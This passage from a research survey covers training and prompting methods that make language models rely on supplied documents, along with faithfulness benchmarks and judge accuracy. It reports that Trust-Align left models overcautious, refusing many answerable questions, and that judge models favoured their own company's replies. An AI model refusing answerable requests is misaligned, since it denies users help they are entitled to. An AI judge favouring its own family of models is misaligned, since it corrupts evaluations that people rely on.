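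The kind of training seems to matter. In Ovadia and colleagues' test, models trained with paraphrases lost less than those trained only on the articles. Llama-2 scored 52.0% with paraphrases and 32.6% with the articles alone. Han and colleagues used far more varied text and included questions with explained answers, which may have preserved or improved their models' ability to use documents. No experiment here changed only one of these factors, so the reason for the conflicting results is uncertain.

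Higher accuracy from combining fine-tuning with supplied facts doesn't mean less unsupported content, because some of the correct answers may come from the model's weights. The same applies to Shen and colleagues' tests with distracting passages.

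## Training that weakens or strengthens a model's reliance on the supplied text

Knowledge conflicts, where the supplied text contradicts what a model learned in training, help researchers find out whether the model answered from the text or from its weights. Suppose a company extends its refund period from 14 days to 30, but the model's weights still hold the old figure. If the model is given the new policy and answers 30 days, it must have used the document. If the document also said 14 days, an answer of 14 days could have come from either source.

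Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model into a chat model by fine-tuning it on a mixture of requests and good replies. Many of the requests include a text to work from, so this training should make the model rely more on supplied text. It does at first, but the effect can fade as training continues.

### Knowledge conflicts during instruction tuning

Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, tested models at intervals during instruction tuning. They used versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Pythia with about 7 billion weights each, and trained them for up to two passes through one of three popular instruction datasets. The tests contained three kinds of conflict:

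- biographies of 500 real people, with details such as names and achievements changed
- 400 questions about passages that describe invented world events
- instructions to end a famous saying with the wrong word, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder" after "Absence makes the heart grow"

They counted how often a reply contained the answer that the text or instruction called for, and how often it contained the answer from the model's original training.

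Llama-2-7B followed the supplied text in about 30% of conflicts before instruction tuning. Training on the TULU dataset raised this to 60%, but further training lowered it to about 35%. On the invented events, the rate rose from 40% to almost 90% and then declined gradually. On the sayings, it rose from 40% to 70% well before the end of the first pass and then fell.

Meanwhile, the model's average score on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension kept rising. A developer who watched only those scores would have no reason to stop training. The reading comprehension test doesn't reveal the problem because its passages are factually accurate, so a model can do well while relying partly on its weights.

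Goyal and colleagues found the same rise and fall with the other models and datasets. Telling the model to give the text priority did not prevent the decline. However, all three models date from 2023, and commercial models usually go through further training that this experiment did not cover.

### Training examples that a model can answer without the text

Goyal and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning weakens a model's reliance on supplied passages by teaching it facts that contradict them. Their test passages gave false capitals, such as Lyon for France. They removed every example that mentioned a country or capital from the Alpaca instruction dataset, about 5% of the total, but reliance on the passages still fell.

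The decline does not seem to come from having too few training examples that include a text. Training only on the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that include one produced the same decline, as did training on SQuAD, a reading comprehension dataset in which every passage contains the answer word for word.

The effect of training depended on whether the model needed the passage to answer. If a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin and the question asks which instrument she played, the model needs the passage. If the passage is about Einstein instead, the model may be able to answer without it. To find examples of the second kind, Goyal and colleagues measured how well the model could predict the target replies without the passages. When they dropped the quarter of all training examples that it predicted best, reliance on supplied text barely fell during training on Alpaca and did not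 fall during training on SQuAD.

The Einstein examples would do harm only later in training because the Emmy examples have more influence at first. In ordinary fine-tuning, each example pushes up the score of the correct next token with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 0.1 for "violin" in the Emmy example and 0.7 in the Einstein example. The pushes are 0.9 and 0.3, so the Emmy examples dominate and train the model to use the passage. Later, the probabilities might be 0.98 and 0.9. The pushes are then 0.02 and 0.1, so the Einstein examples dominate. The model can improve on those by relying more on Einstein's name, which its weights already connect with the violin.

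Goyal and colleagues formalized this with a model that has a single attention layer and an input of three tokens: the answer in the passage $c$ (such as "Bangkok"), the subject $s$ ("Thailand") and the relation $r$ ("capital"). In simplified notation, the score of a possible answer $a$ is

$$f(a) = \sigma_c\, v_c(a) + \sigma_s\, v_s(a) + \sigma_r\, v_r(a),$$

where each $\sigma$ is the attention given to a token, and each $v(a)$ is how strongly that token favors the answer $a$. In a knowledge conflict, $c$ and $s$ favor different answers, so the balance between $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_s$ decides which one the model gives. Under several assumptions, they proved that the first training step moves attention towards the passage and the second moves it back towards the subject.

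A proof about two steps in such a small model can't establish what happens in Llama-2. Average attention to the passage also rose and then fell in Llama-2, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in answers. The filtering experiments are stronger evidence because filtering the training data largely removed the decline.

This result complicates the advice to avoid training on facts a model doesn't know. That advice follows from Gekhman and colleagues' work, in which such training made a model worse at recalling facts it did know, but their examples included no passages. When an example includes a passage, an unknown fact is useful because the model has to get it from the passage.

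Goyal and colleagues also tried adding examples with deliberately false passages, so that the model would be wrong if it answered from its weights. When the added data was 10% the size of Alpaca, the model followed the altered biographies much more often. But it did no better on the sayings, and its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Another remedy, training only the weights that determine attention, helped with the invented events but not with the biographies or sayings.

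### Finding a sentence in a long text

Instruction tuning can also make a model worse at finding information in the supplied text when there is no conflict. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked models for the information in that sentence. Most of the open instruction-tuned models they tested made more errors than their pretrained versions.

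The cause seems to lie partly in the markers that chat software inserts to show which words came from the user and which from the assistant. The same fine-tuned models made fewer errors without these markers. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, reproduced 92.1% of the key words with the markers and 95.8% without them, so it had not lost the ability to find the sentence. The markers also reduced the attention that models gave to the user's words, which include any supplied document.

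Like Goyal and colleagues, Wang and colleagues suspected training examples that a model can answer from its weights. They scored each training reply $Y$ by how much attention a reference model gave to the user's words $X$ while producing it:

$$s(Y) = \frac{1}{|Y|}\sum_{y \in Y}\, \max_{h}\, \sum_{x \in X} \text{Att}_h(y, x),$$

where $h$ ranges over the attention heads in one middle layer, which are separate attention calculations that run side by side. A reply counted as dependent on the user's text if its score was above 0.6. Only 10% to 23% of the replies in three common datasets passed this threshold.

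They then added a special indicator token to the requests for these replies, so that the model could learn to associate it with closer attention to the user's text. During testing, they added the token to every request. They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning for three models on three datasets. Accuracy on SQuAD improved in all nine comparisons, though only by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Recall of hidden sentences improved most for Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, rising from 33.8% to 70.1%.

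That model also had the largest loss in general quality. Its average GPT-4 rating on a set of varied requests fell from 6.49 to 5.74 out of 10, and ratings fell in two of the other eight comparisons. A developer might avoid this loss by using the indicator only when a request includes a document, but Wang and colleagues report ratings only with the indicator on.

### Asking for the narrator's opinion

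The simplest way to increase reliance on a text is to change the prompt. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) compares prompts that directly tell the model to read the text with prompts that present the text as a narrator's statement and ask for the narrator's opinion. For example, a prompt of the second kind might quote a guide named Anna and ask when, in Anna's opinion, the Harbour Museum opened. The model's own knowledge of the museum is then not enough to answer the question, because Anna could be wrong. The paper also recommends worked examples in which the text contradicts the facts and the answer follows the text.

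Prompts are easy to change, but their effects are hard to measure fairly. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports that the prompts at the two ends of its comparison produced replies in different formats, and that the scoring method was more sensitive to some formats than to others. The scores therefore could not show how much the prompts had changed the model's reliance on the text. The paper also measured a large benefit from supplied facts, partly because the comparison prompt forbade the model to answer from its own knowledge.

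### Context-DPO

*Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the model's weights using direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of fine-tuning that shows the model a preferred and a rejected reply to the same request. Preparing the training data takes four steps.

1. Take one or more linked facts from Wikidata, a public database. For example, the footballer Bobby Moore was a citizen of the United Kingdom, whose head of state is Charles III.
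2. Replace one or more of the facts. In the altered version, Moore is American and the head of state of the United States is Željko Komšić, a Bosnian politician.
3. Have GPT-4 write a description of each person or place, then insert the false details into the descriptions.
4. Ask for the head of state of Moore's country. The preferred reply reasons through the altered facts and ends with Komšić, while the rejected reply reasons through the true ones and ends with Charles III.

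For an input $x$ with preferred reply $y_w$ and rejected reply $y_l$, the training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

averaged over all the training pairs. Here $r(y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely training has made the reply $y$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the original model, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so $r$ is zero for both replies and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training makes the preferred reply about 148 ($e^5$) times more likely and the rejected one 148 times less likely. The loss is then $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 10) \approx 0.31$. The constant $\beta$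 controls how far the model can drift from the original.

The table shows how often replies gave the answer in the altered text. Each cell gives results, in order, for the original model with a plain prompt, the original model with a stricter prompt that combines the narrator's opinion with direct instructions, and the model after Context-DPO with no special prompt. The first two columns use ConFiQA, which also supplied the training data, and the third uses altered passages from Natural Questions.

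| Model | ConFiQA, one fact changed | ConFiQA, several linked facts changed | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.5% / 77.3% / 92.3% | 38.8% / 50.7% / 52.7% | 50.8% / 77.8% / 88.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35.8% / 32.7% / 69.7% | 21.7% / 13.0% / 48.9% | 60.7% / 87.4% / 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.3% / 60.3% / 78.6% | 14.1% / 26.7% / 46.7% | 54.5% / 85.0% / 94.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 24.0% / 58.0% / 74.3% | 10.0% / 31.0% / 54.9% | 54.8% / 87.0% / 92.5% |

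Context-DPO beat the stricter prompt every time, but often by much less than the paper's headline figures suggest. Bi and colleagues report an average improvement of 280% for Qwen2-7B and 35% for Llama-2-7B on ConFiQA, relative to the plain prompt. Relative to the stricter prompt, the same calculation gives about 49% and 9%. (Their figure of 78% for Llama-3-8B doesn't match their own results, which give about 99%.)

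Natural Questions is the fairer test because the models had not trained on passages in its format. On that test, the stricter prompt alone produced 71% to 85% of the improvement that Context-DPO produced. Training had a clearer advantage in keeping the original answer out of replies, which could mention it alongside the altered one. Llama-3-8B mentioned the original answer in 26.0% of its replies with the stricter prompt, compared with 8.5% after training. Prompting was also less dependable, since the stricter prompt lowered Llama-3-8B's scores on ConFiQA.

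Bi and colleagues conclude that ordinary supervised fine-tuning is not enough. When they fine-tuned the models only on the preferred replies, the scores in the table changed by at most about two points. This suggests that the training hardly affected the models, perhaps because of its settings. Goyal and colleagues, however, markedly improved results on altered biographies with supervised training on false passages. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) also adds ConFiQA's altered passages to its training data to make models rely less on what they have memorized.

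In every Context-DPO training pair, the text contains an answer and the preferred reply gives it. The method therefore teaches a model which source to follow when the text conflicts with what the model already knows, but not what to do when the text lacks the answer.

### Trust-Align

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) also used DPO to teach abstention. Its method, Trust-Align, starts with about 10,000 questions from the datasets ASQA (factual questions that need long answers), QAMPARI (questions with many answers) and ELI5 (questions that need explanations).

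1. Find documents for each question and select five that together contain as much of the reference answer as the first hundred search results.
2. Make about 70,000 combinations of questions and documents, some with relevant documents replaced by similar ones that lack the answer.
3. If the documents support an answer, have GPT-4 combine the reference claims and their citations into the preferred reply. If they do not, make a refusal the preferred reply.
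4. Collect flawed replies from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. About 40,000 of its replies contained at least one error.
5. Rank these by the severity and frequency of their errors, keep roughly the worst half as rejected replies, and train with DPO on the resulting 19,000 pairs.

Song and colleagues look for five errors, all of which they call hallucination: inaccurate answers, answering when the documents are insufficient, refusing when they are sufficient, redundant citations, and citations that don't support the statement. Only some of these involve unsupported content. Their Trust-Score averages three F1 scores, which measure decisions to answer or refuse, correctness of the answers, and support from the cited documents. They use an entailment classifier to assess the citations.

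Qwen-2.5-7B did best with prompting alone among the nine small models tested, so it is a demanding comparison for Trust-Align. The first number in each table cell is for the original model with two worked examples in its prompt, and the second is for the same model after Trust-Align.

| Dataset | Answerable from the documents | Questions answered | Answer-or-refuse score | Correctness score | Citation score |
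|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64.3% | 92.1% / 59.5% | 54.3 / 66.2 | 58.9 / 55.0 | 75.5 / 83.6 |
| QAMPARI | 29.5% | 56.3% / 32.1% | 63.7 / 70.7 | 28.9 / 30.1 | 39.3 / 53.5 |
| ELI5 | 20.7% | 82.7% / 21.0% | 37.1 / 63.8 | 28.3 / 24.3 | 44.1 / 47.0 |

After training, the model answered close to the right number of questions on each dataset, but not always the right ones. Its answer-or-refuse score was between 64 and 71, while a model that answered the same number at random would score about 50. Its citations supported its statements better, but its correctness score fell on two of the three datasets.

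Prompting caused the opposite problem in Llama-3-8B, which answered only 1.5% of the questions in ASQA when prompted and 56.4% after Trust-Align. The models needed training examples with insufficient documents to learn when to refuse. Without them, trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B answered every question. As with RAFT and the other methods that train on distracting passages, what the model learns to do with an unhelpful document depends on the target reply.

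Preference training contributed less here than one might expect from Context-DPO. On QAMPARI, Qwen-2.5-7B's overall Trust-Score was 44.0 with prompting, 50.9 after supervised fine-tuning alone and 51.4 with DPO. On ASQA, the three scores were more evenly spaced, at 62.9, 65.8 and 68.3.

The model can also become too cautious with unfamiliar questions. Song and colleagues tested Trust-Align on ExpertQA, a set of questions from specialists not used in training. It brought Llama-3-8B level with a prompted GPT-4 on the overall score (54.9 against 54.7), but the trained model answered only 16.4% of the questions, and its correctness score was well below GPT-4's (27.4 against 41.3). About 31% of the questions were answerable, judging from the score of a model that answered them all, so the trained model must have declined at least 47% of the answerable ones. The Trust-Align model in Thakur and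 colleagues' *Minecraft* test was similarly overcautious.

### Reinforcement learning and reasoning steps

DPO uses a fixed set of replies. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own replies during training, and those that earn a higher reward become more likely. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) describes a set of tasks for this kind of training. GPT-4o writes questions and passages from collected facts. Some passages state the answer directly, some require reasoning, and some contain inconsistencies that the model has to notice. Others contain false facts that contradict common sense, so a model cannot succeed only by recalling what it knows. Because GPT-4o writes each passage from a known fact, the researchers know the expected answer in advance.

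A model can reach a correct final answer through reasoning that doesn't keep to the supplied text. Suppose one passage says that the Harbour Museum opened in the same year as the town's railway station, and another says that the station opened in 1931. A model could combine the two passages, or it could recall 1931 from its weights and add an invented remark about the architect. A reward based only on the date would give both replies the same score.

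*GRACE* (2026) therefore judges each reasoning step separately. A step is faithful if every claim it introduces is either directly supported by the supplied references or follows logically from them. Combining facts from two passages is allowed, and so is applying a rule that the text states. For a set of references $R$, a question $q$ and a sequence of steps $S$, the task is to produce

$$f(R, q, S) \rightarrow \{(y_i, g_i, e_i)\}_{i=1}^{n},$$

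where $y_i$ labels step $i$ as faithful or unfaithful, $g_i$ gives the type of error and $e_i$ explains the decision.

This definition concerns only whether the written steps keep to the text. The steps might still not reflect how the model reached its answer. Checking the steps is harder than checking a calculation, because deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage requires a judgment about meaning.

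### Training on documents and following instructions

Training a model to keep to supplied documents can make it worse at other requests. In *Dancing in Chains*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on the original LLaMA, on question answering and summarization with supplied documents. The model became more faithful to the documents, but GPT-4's ratings of how well it followed general instructions fell by 37.9%.

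Shorter replies explain only part of the drop in ratings. The target answers averaged 6 tokens for Natural Questions and 76 for news summaries, compared with 305 for replies in general instruction data. A model trained on such short targets may give a one-line answer to a request for an essay. On a sample of requests from the Alpaca dataset, ratings fell by 36.8% overall, and still fell by 22.0% among replies whose length had hardly changed.

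Wu and colleagues also tried the reverse order, training LLaMA-7B first on tasks with documents and then on general instructions. Its instruction-following score rose from 0.30 to 0.74, but its faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers fell from 0.82 to 0.55. They had removed every example with a supplied text from the instruction data to keep the two kinds of training separate. Ordinary instruction datasets include some such examples, so the loss in a typical chat model would probably be smaller.

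Mixing the two kinds of data reduced the conflict, and a method called RESET reduced it further. RESET takes a model trained on the mixture and generates several replies to each request with different amounts of randomness. Automatic judges rate the replies for instruction following, faithfulness and task performance, and the model trains further on the best one. With 8,000 additional examples, RESET raised faithfulness scores by up to 18.8% compared with mixing alone, while instruction following stayed about the same. A smaller set of better examples gave improvements of up to 31.3%.

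The same kinds of judges selected the training replies and graded the final model, so some of the improvement may come from learning to produce replies those judges score highly. Wu and colleagues tested the model on some datasets it had not trained on, which guards against memorized answers but not against flaws in the judges.

### Repeating a false document

A model that follows its source more reliably also repeats the source's errors more reliably. In tests with altered passages, a high score means that the model often repeated those errors. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) took about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren and had a language model write passages supporting a false answer. In one example, the question is why a tree branch floats on water, and the passage says that wood is magnetic. Choosing "wood is magnetic" counts as correct because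 the prompt tells the model to use only the information in the passage.

GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original questions correctly without a passage. With the false passages, it gave the answer they supported 47.5% of the time. People found the supported answer in 95% of a sample, so the passages were clear. Ming and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's result as a serious lack of faithfulness. They are right if the aim is to test whether the model follows the instruction, but a pupil using the model for homework would be better off if it never gave the false answers.

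*FaithEval* tested 18 existing chat models without training them to be more faithful to the supplied text. Context-DPO, a method that does train for this, raised the share of ConFiQA questions on which Llama-3-8B repeated a single false fact in the text from 35.8% to 69.7%. Bi and colleagues found that the trained models did almost as well as before on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and concluded that the method does not harm factuality. This result shows that the models kept their knowledge, but because the test supplied no documents, it does not show whether they would use that knowledge to question a false passage.

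The preferred replies in Context-DPO also state the false fact as if it were true. For the old Harbour Museum leaflet, a more helpful reply might say that the leaflet gives 17:00 as the Sunday closing time but that the museum now closes at 15:00. This reply would fail under ConFiQA's scoring rules because it mentions the original answer. Neither the training nor the scoring rewards a model for warning the user.

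Models can sometimes recognize a problem in the supplied text if prompted to look for one. In another *FaithEval* test, two documents gave different answers, and models were instructed to reply "conflict" if they found more than one answer. GPT-4 models did so 89.4% of the time on average, compared with 5.8% for Microsoft's small Phi-3 models. When the documents agreed, the instruction lowered accuracy from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

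When the only document supplied is wrong, the model has no other document to compare it with and must rely on its own knowledge. Some researchers have made this comparison between document and knowledge a goal of training. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* describes work on "situated faithfulness", which means trusting a text when trust is warranted. This is difficult because an outdated model may be as confident about a 14-day refund period as it is that wood isn't magnetic. It should follow a document that contradicts it about the refund period, but not one that contradicts it about wood. To tell these cases apart, the model needs to consider whether the fact could have changed and how reliable the document is. A training pair with a single altered passage does not teach this.

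## Commercial models given a full document

Many businesses never fine-tune the commercial model they use, and only prompt it to answer from a document. Ming and colleagues tested models this way with false documents. Two public leaderboards, FACTS Grounding and Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard, test them with ordinary documents. Both use automatic checkers, and changing the checker can move a model's score by more than ten points.

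### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding on December 17, 2024. The benchmark has 1,719 tasks, 859 of them private so that developers can't train on them. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that each human-written task contains a document from the web, a request that calls for a long reply, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens, run up to 32,000, and come from fields such as finance, medicine and law. In one task, the document describes how American courts have interpreted a rule on medical marijuana prosecutions, and the user asks what the First Circuit concluded. Jacovi and colleagues excluded requests that need creativity, mathematics, complex reasoning or expert knowledge, so a capable model should manage to answer all of them from the text.

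Judge models assess each reply in two stages.

1. They decide whether the reply adequately addresses the request. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, a reply that mentions only "challenges" fails, even if the document supports it.
2. They decide whether the document supports every claim in the reply. A single unsupported claim makes the whole reply fail, but greetings and opinions need no support.

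The second stage measures faithfulness, not factuality. The score is the percentage of replies that pass both stages, averaged over the judges.

The first stage is lenient. In version 1 of the benchmark, a reply failed this stage only if all three judges found it inadequate. In a test on 450 replies, each judge alone appears to have missed 63% to 81% of the inadequate ones.

### Scores in December 2025

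Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2 on December 9, 2025. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the same tasks but replaced the judges and revised their instructions. They reported these scores for 15 models, with 95% margins of error.

| Model | FACTS Grounding score, version 2, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 |
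| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 ± 3.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with thinking | 61.8 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 ± 2.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 ± 2.3 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 ± 2.4 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 ± 2.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 ± 3.0 |

Newer models did not always score higher. Gemini 3 Pro was 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 was almost 20 points below GPT-5.

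A reply fails if it contains unsupported content or doesn't answer the request, so GPT-5's score of 69.6 doesn't mean that 30.4% of its replies contained unsupported content. Cheng and colleagues report only the combined score. For version 1, Jacovi and colleagues gave scores before and after disqualifying inadequate replies. In December 2024, this step lowered GPT-4o's score from 79.8 to 78.8, and no model's average score fell by more than 3 points. Unsupported claims therefore caused most failures in version 1. The same may be true of version 2, but its new judges could be stricter about what counts as an adequate reply.

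The leaderboard also has a search test and a memory test, but they use different questions, so the difference between a model's two scores does not measure the benefit of search. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 73.2 with search and 30.6 from memory, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 63.9 and 63.2. The memory test uses single facts from Wikipedia that five open models had all failed to recall. The search test mostly uses questions that combine several facts, such as the sum of three boxers' birth years, and leaves out any that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. Both tests compare the answer with a reference answer, so neither measures whether a model kept to the pages it found.

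The best score had risen only slightly by March 25, 2026, when The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 first on FACTS Grounding with 76.2. If that score is from version 2, its small lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro's December score could be due to chance. Developers have since released successors to all of these models, and the scores may not apply to the newer models.

### The effect of changing the judges

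The top score was 83.6 in December 2024, for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 74.2 a year later. The judges changed in between, so the drop doesn't show that models became less faithful. Version 1 used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges, and version 2 uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.

Cheng and colleagues tested old and new judges on the same 320 replies. Human raters had found 252 of the replies fully supported by the document and 68 not fully supported. The counts in the table follow from the precision and recall reported in the paper.

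| Judge | Replies passed | Unsupported replies caught, of 68 | Supported replies wrongly failed, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (version 1) | 95.9% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (version 1) | 84.7% | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (version 1) | 77.2% | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (version 2) | 76.6% | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (version 2) | 64.1% | 46 | 69 |
| People | 78.8% | | |

On average, the old judges passed 85.9% of these replies and the new ones passed 70.3%. The change of judges alone would lower the score for this set by almost 16 points. Actual scores seem to have fallen by about as much. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, a page that collects developers' scores, lists 87.8 for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, apparently from version 1. The two models' version 2 scores are 13.6 and 15.4 points lower, although the Pro preview may differ from the model Cheng and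 colleagues tested.

The new judges catch far more unsupported replies, but they also fail more good ones. People agreed with only 40% of GPT-5's fail verdicts (46 of 115) and 44% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The human verdict of 78.8% is about halfway between those of the two sets of judges, so version 1 probably overstated models' faithfulness and version 2 probably understates it.

The old judges did better on the set of about 400 human-rated replies that Jacovi and colleagues used to choose them. GPT-4o caught 68% of the unsupported replies in that set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 44%. On the later set, they caught 29%, 28% and 15%, respectively. One possible reason is that the later set contained replies from newer models, whose errors may be subtler. If so, scores on a benchmark with fixed judges would gradually become too high.

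If we know how often the judges are wrong, we can try to estimate how often a model's replies are really supported. Suppose a share $t$ of a model's replies is fully supported. Averaged over the two new judges, 78.0% of supported replies and 41.9% of unsupported ones pass. Ignoring replies that fail to answer the request, the expected score is

$$s = 78.0\,t + 41.9\,(1-t).$$

A model whose replies were all faithful would score only 78, so the leading scores are close to that maximum. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 74.2 gives $t \approx 0.89$, and Claude 4.5 Opus's 62.1 gives $t \approx 0.56$.

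These estimates can't be taken literally. The formula gives a score of 42 to a model with unsupported content in every reply, but o3 scored 36.2 and o4-mini 29.3, so the judges must make errors at different rates for different models. O3's unsupported claims may be easier to spot, its replies may contain more of them, or it may fail to answer the request more often. The calculation does show that a score in the mid-70s is compatible with far fewer than one in four replies being unfaithful.

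Human ratings are better evidence than the scores for long replies to a document. Raters found unsupported content in about one in seven of the replies used to choose the first judges and in 21% of the later 320 replies. Neither figure is the rate of unsupported content for a particular model.

### Do judges favor their own company's models?

Google runs the benchmark, and a Google model led in both versions. Each version used one judge from Google and the rest from competing companies. Jacovi and colleagues found that the version 1 judges rated their own replies an average of 3.23% higher than other models' replies, and used several judges to limit this bias.

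Self-preference doesn't explain Google's lead in version 1. GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 79.2 on the public tasks and itself 70.7. The Claude judge did rank Claude 3.5 Sonnet first on those tasks, but it ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash first on the private ones. Version 2 has no Claude judge, which could put Anthropic's models at a small disadvantage, but a bias of about 3 points would be too small to explain the 12-point gap between Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

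Differences between judges matter more than self-preference. On the public tasks in December 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 69.2% of o1-preview's replies at the second stage, while GPT-4o passed only 50.1% of them.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, which sells retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in the subject, has run its Hallucination Leaderboard since 2023. Its researchers and collaborators at three universities critically examine the leaderboard's method in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). They explain that, for the original leaderboard, Vectara asks each model to summarize an article concisely, using only what the article contains. A small classifier called HHEM then flags the summaries it classifies as containing hallucination, meaning information that contradicts the article or that the article doesn't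 support. The leaderboard reports the percentage of summaries flagged and separately tracks replies of five words or fewer as refusals.

The original articles came from sources such as CNN, the BBC and Wikipedia. Their median length was 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer. Summarizing such short texts gives a model few opportunities for error. Scores eventually clustered near the top, so Vectara introduced a harder dataset nearly two years after the first release. In *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, Awadallah and Mendelevitch describe an expansion from 1,000 to over 7,700 articles, some of them longer and more complex.

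Some models that had rates of about 1% on the old articles have rates above 10% on the new ones. The change in articles could explain this increase without any decline in the models. Longer articles may lead to longer summaries, which are more likely to contain at least one unsupported claim at the same error rate per claim. Complex articles probably also raise the error rate per claim, and the classifier may make different mistakes on them. Rates from the two datasets therefore can't be compared, even for the same model.

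The classifier is also a weak point. Tamber and colleagues tested HHEM-2.1-Open, a version with only 110 million weights, on summaries from *RAGTruth*. Its balanced accuracy was 64.4%, although its training data included other parts of that dataset. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad summaries a classifier catches and the share of good ones it passes, so guessing would score 50%. The best method they tested on these summaries, a prompted GPT-4o, scored 85.1%.

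### FaithBench and FaithJudge

FaithBench is a harder test for automatic checkers. It contains 75 articles from Vectara's original leaderboard on which automatic checkers often disagreed, each with summaries from ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human annotators labelled content that the article did not support as "benign" if world knowledge supported it, "questionable" if the case was unclear, and "unwanted" otherwise.

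HHEM's balanced accuracy on whole summaries was 52.6%, barely better than guessing. This understates its usual performance because HHEM was one of the checkers used to select the articles. But o3-mini, which was not used to select them, reached only 68.8% with its reasoning set to high.

Tamber and colleagues then developed FaithJudge, which gives the judge model examples of mistakes people have already found in summaries of the same article.

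1. Take an article for which people have annotated summaries from several models.
2. Show the judge the article and those summaries, with each unsupported passage marked and labeled.
3. Give the judge a new summary of the article and ask whether it contains hallucination.

In a test of FaithJudge, o3-mini judged each FaithBench summary with the other nine as examples. Its balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%, counting only summaries that people had labeled unwanted or fully consistent. It flagged 322 of the 396 unwanted summaries and 27 of the 203 consistent ones. FaithJudge's ranking of the ten models was also closer to the human ranking than that of Vectara's existing leaderboard. FaithJudge put 6 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the wrong order, and the leaderboard put 16.

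FaithJudge is much less reliable for additions that happen to be true. It flagged only 34 of the 84 summaries whose worst fault was benign content, so its rates probably leave out much of the unsupported content that wouldn't mislead anyone. The judges that Priyanka and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. FaithBench's annotators also often disagreed about benign and questionable cases, which limits how accurate any judge can appear. Tamber and colleagues noticed some mistaken labels as well.

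The method works only for documents that already have human annotations. To cover more than summaries, Tamber and colleagues added three sets from *RAGTruth*: news summaries, answers to questions from supplied passages, and business descriptions written from structured data. The table shows what percentage of replies failed in their 2025 results.

| Model | FaithBench summaries (72) | RAGTruth summaries (150) | Questions (139) | Business descriptions (150) | All (511) |
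|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, experimental | 25.0% | 9.3% | 0.7% | 4.0% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.2% | 6.7% | 0.7% | 13.3% | 10.2% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 34.7% | 8.0% | 6.5% | 12.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 15.3% | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 40.3% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 20.0% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.9% | 14.7% | 9.4% | 12.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.4% | 12.7% | 12.2% | 51.3% | 28.4% |

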